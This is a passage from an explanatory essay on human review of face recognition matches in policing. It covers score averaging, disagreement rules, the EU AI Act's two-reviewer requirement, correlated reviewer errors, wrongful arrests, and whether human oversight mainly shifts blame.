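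*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar pattern in other research: people who judge before seeing advice rely less on wrong advice, but experts who do so also make less use of accurate advice. Judging first seems to make people rely less on the machine without making them better at telling when it is wrong. None of this research used faces. The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues doesn't show what difference the order makes, because all the participants judged first.

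The first judgement is more useful when a program combines it with the network's score. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with existing ratings of 84 face pairs by 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. They rescaled a network's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged the two. The network alone had an AUC of 0.947. Averaging helped most when the person and the network were about equally accurate. People with an AUC as low as about 0.855 could still improve on the network's result, but most people below that level made it worse. In 18 of the 73 pairings, the averaged score was less accurate than the network alone.

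Phillips and colleagues therefore used the average only if the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the network's, and otherwise used the network's score alone. This raised the mean AUC from 0.962 to 0.969, and no result was worse than the network's own. But they chose the 0.092 limit using the same ratings on which they measured the benefit, which makes the gain look larger than it would be with new people. In a second set of ratings, by 184 people, the best limit was 0.188, so an agency would have to set its own limit by testing its reviewers against its software. The network in the main analysis dates from 2015, and fewer people are likely to perform nearly as well as a current one.

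### Sending only some cases to people

Reviewers' time is limited, so a system could decide clear cases automatically and send people only those with scores near the threshold. This reduces errors only if people do better than the network on those cases. Suppose that a network is wrong about 7 percent of all pairs, and that a fifth of the pairs lie near the threshold and account for 5 of those 7 percentage points. The network is then wrong about a quarter of these uncertain pairs. If reviewers are wrong about only 20 percent of them, the overall error rate falls to 6 percent. If reviewers find them hard too and are wrong about 30 percent, it rises to 8 percent.

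A score near the threshold is also a poor sign that the network relied on a shortcut. Two strangers in identical glasses may score well above the threshold, and the system would then treat the false match as a clear case. Knowledge of the network's features could help to choose which pairs a person should review. For example, the program could hide the glasses in every matching pair and send a reviewer any pair whose score then falls below the threshold. It could also send pairs who appear to be of different sexes, which commercial systems have accepted as matches and people easily reject. None of the face-matching experiments described above tried either method.

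Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a different rule. A person and a machine judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. If each person is right with probability $h$, the machine is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

$$A = hm + h^2(1-m) + h(1-h)m$$

The terms cover cases where the first person and the machine are both right, only the first person is right, and only the machine is right. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time and a system that is right 93 percent of the time would together be right 94 percent of the time, and would need a second person in 24 percent of cases. In the earlier example, the same reviewer reached only 88 percent by looking at the system's advice.

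Berger and colleagues tested the rule by recombining more than 41,000 decisions that people had already made in ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. On average, the rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the machine's advice. It did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all from a task in which people alone were right only 51.1 percent of the time. The rule required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. None of the data concerned face matching. Nobody in the study worked under the rule, so it is unclear how reviewers would behave if they knew they were settling a dispute.

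The average hides a serious drawback for police work. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the machine was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the machine was wrong. In cases where the machine was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who had not seen the machine's answer, disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time. Some of the same cases evidently misled both people and machines.

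### Two reviewers under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm an identification by a remote biometric identification system before anyone may act on it. Article 14(5), in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires these people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines such systems as those that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The definition excludes systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, as phones do, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

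The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation. Police are not exempt automatically, but a member state can exempt them by law. The requirement would more often apply to a private business, such as a shop that searches for suspected shoplifters, if other laws allowed it to use such a system. In the United States, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid searched for suspected shoplifters this way, using poor pictures and badly trained staff, who confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

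The two-person rule applies from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, it was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed it. Under that amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers a system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

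To compare possible rules, suppose that a system has reported a match, and that each reviewer accepts 80 percent of right candidates and 20 percent of wrong ones:

| Rule | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% |
| Second reviewer decides if the first disagrees with the system | 96% | 36% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 64% | 4% |
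| Both must accept, errors correlated at 0.5 | 72% | 12% |

Letting a second reviewer settle disagreements rejects few correct candidates but accepts more wrong ones than a single reviewer would. Requiring both reviewers to accept a candidate reduces wrong matches but rejects more correct ones, which makes sense when a wrong match could put someone in jail.

The last two rows show how much this protection depends on the reviewers being independent. If each accepts a wrong candidate with probability $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the probability that both accept is

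$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ = 0.2 and no correlation, this is 0.04. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, three times as much.

Two reviewers can often make the same mistake without talking to each other. Suppose a third of the wrong candidates are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts a lookalike 60 percent of the time and never accepts any other wrong candidate. Each reviewer then accepts 20 percent of all wrong candidates. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same wrong candidate 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Instead, both accept 36 percent of the lookalikes (0.6 × 0.6), which is 12 percent of all wrong candidates. Searches of large galleries tend to return such lookalikes.

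Other causes of correlation are easier to remove. Article 14(5) requires separate verification, but it does not require the second reviewer to be unaware of the first reviewer's conclusion or the similarity score. An agency could hide both and mix the candidate with photographs that the system did not select, so that the second reviewer would at least not know which face the system had picked. The rule has not yet begun to apply, so it cannot yet be evaluated.

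### Before police act on a match

Two reviewers who find the same faces alike also provide less evidence than two whose errors are independent. Suppose a candidate has an even chance of being the right person before anyone reviews the match. With the figures above, reviewers accept right candidates four times as often as wrong ones, so one acceptance raises the chance to 80 percent. A second acceptance raises it to 94 percent if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only to 86 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the second review were replaced by a phone record that is 20 times as likely to place the right person near the crime as a wrong one, the chance would rise from 80 to nearly 99 percent.

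Knowing which features a network uses can help investigators decide which evidence is independent. If an audit shows that a network responds strongly to glasses, a witness who remembers heavy glasses adds little to the network's match between two men who wear them. A detective's comparison of the suspect's hair with the footage also adds little if the network has already used hair.

Sometimes the footage itself contains the contrary evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when US police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition. Places such as Detroit and Indiana already have rules that require separate evidence, but the available records don't show how many wrongful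 arrests these rules have prevented.

### After an error

When police learn that a match was wrong, an engineer could try to find the cause by rerunning the comparison with one property changed at a time. This requires the images, scores and decisions that any useful record of a search would hold, and also the exact version of the software used, because a new version may give the same pictures a different score.

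One case can only suggest a cause. If hiding the glasses removes a false match, it might also remove many correct ones. Suppose an agency has 200 confirmed false matches and 200 confirmed correct ones, and hiding the glasses brings the score below the threshold for 60 of the false matches and 10 of the correct ones. That would be a good reason to test glasses in a controlled audit. It would not prove that glasses caused the errors, because people who wear them may differ from others in age or in the quality of their photographs.

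These proposed logs would keep photographs of innocent people for longer, and they would miss errors that nobody discovers. An agency could limit the first problem by giving only auditors access and deleting the images after a fixed period.

### When people know about a bias and follow it anyway

Telling reviewers about a misleading cue doesn't guarantee that they will correct for it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. A third had no advice, a third had advice from a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that used them and favoured men and Germans.

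The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so a user could see that "male" counted as an advantage. Participants were still just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. They favoured women without advice and men with the generic system. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

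Participants often went against the system's advice, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time even when the gap was large. They also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory system, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and in the researchers' tests its predictions were more accurate than the fair system's. In later interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

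Matching faces differs from choosing between applicants because there is a correct answer and police don't want to arrest the wrong person. But investigators also have reasons to accept a lead, such as pressure to solve a case. A reviewer warned that a system makes more false matches among Black women, for example, may still not know what to do about a particular Black woman on the list. A rule requiring a higher score or more separate evidence for such a match would be easier to follow and check. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly conclude that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and instead monitor the overall results of decisions.

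### Does oversight mainly shift the blame?

Human oversight arguably does more to protect institutions than the people they identify. Reviewers often can't detect a system's errors, particularly when it returns close lookalikes. Yet a rule that a person must confirm every match makes that person responsible for the result. The vendor can say that its software only suggested a lead, and the police can say that an officer made the decision, as Thames Valley Police did after the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. The promise of a human check can also keep a flawed system in use, and the Home Office relied on that promise when tests found bias in the police algorithm.

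Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues note in *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* that people propose adding a human to face recognition far more often than they test whether it works, and that humans also have biases. The Federation of American Scientists also considers a human check insufficient, because the errors occur on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

An imperfect check still stops some errors. A reviewer who accepts 20 percent of wrong candidates rejects the other 80 percent, which would all go through without review. A person can also consider facts that are not in the pictures. Berger and colleagues add that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. The reviewer need not bear all the responsibility, though. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively,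 and to enable those people to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias.

The reply is convincing only where someone has measured how many errors the check stops. Holding a reviewer accountable does little for a wrongly arrested person if the reviewer had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. An agency could measure this by secretly adding candidates it knows are wrong to the reviewers' ordinary work, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from acting on them. If reviewers accepted 30 of 100 such candidates, the agency would know that the check stops roughly 70% of similar errors. Managers who then kept the system unchanged would share responsibility for the errors that followed.
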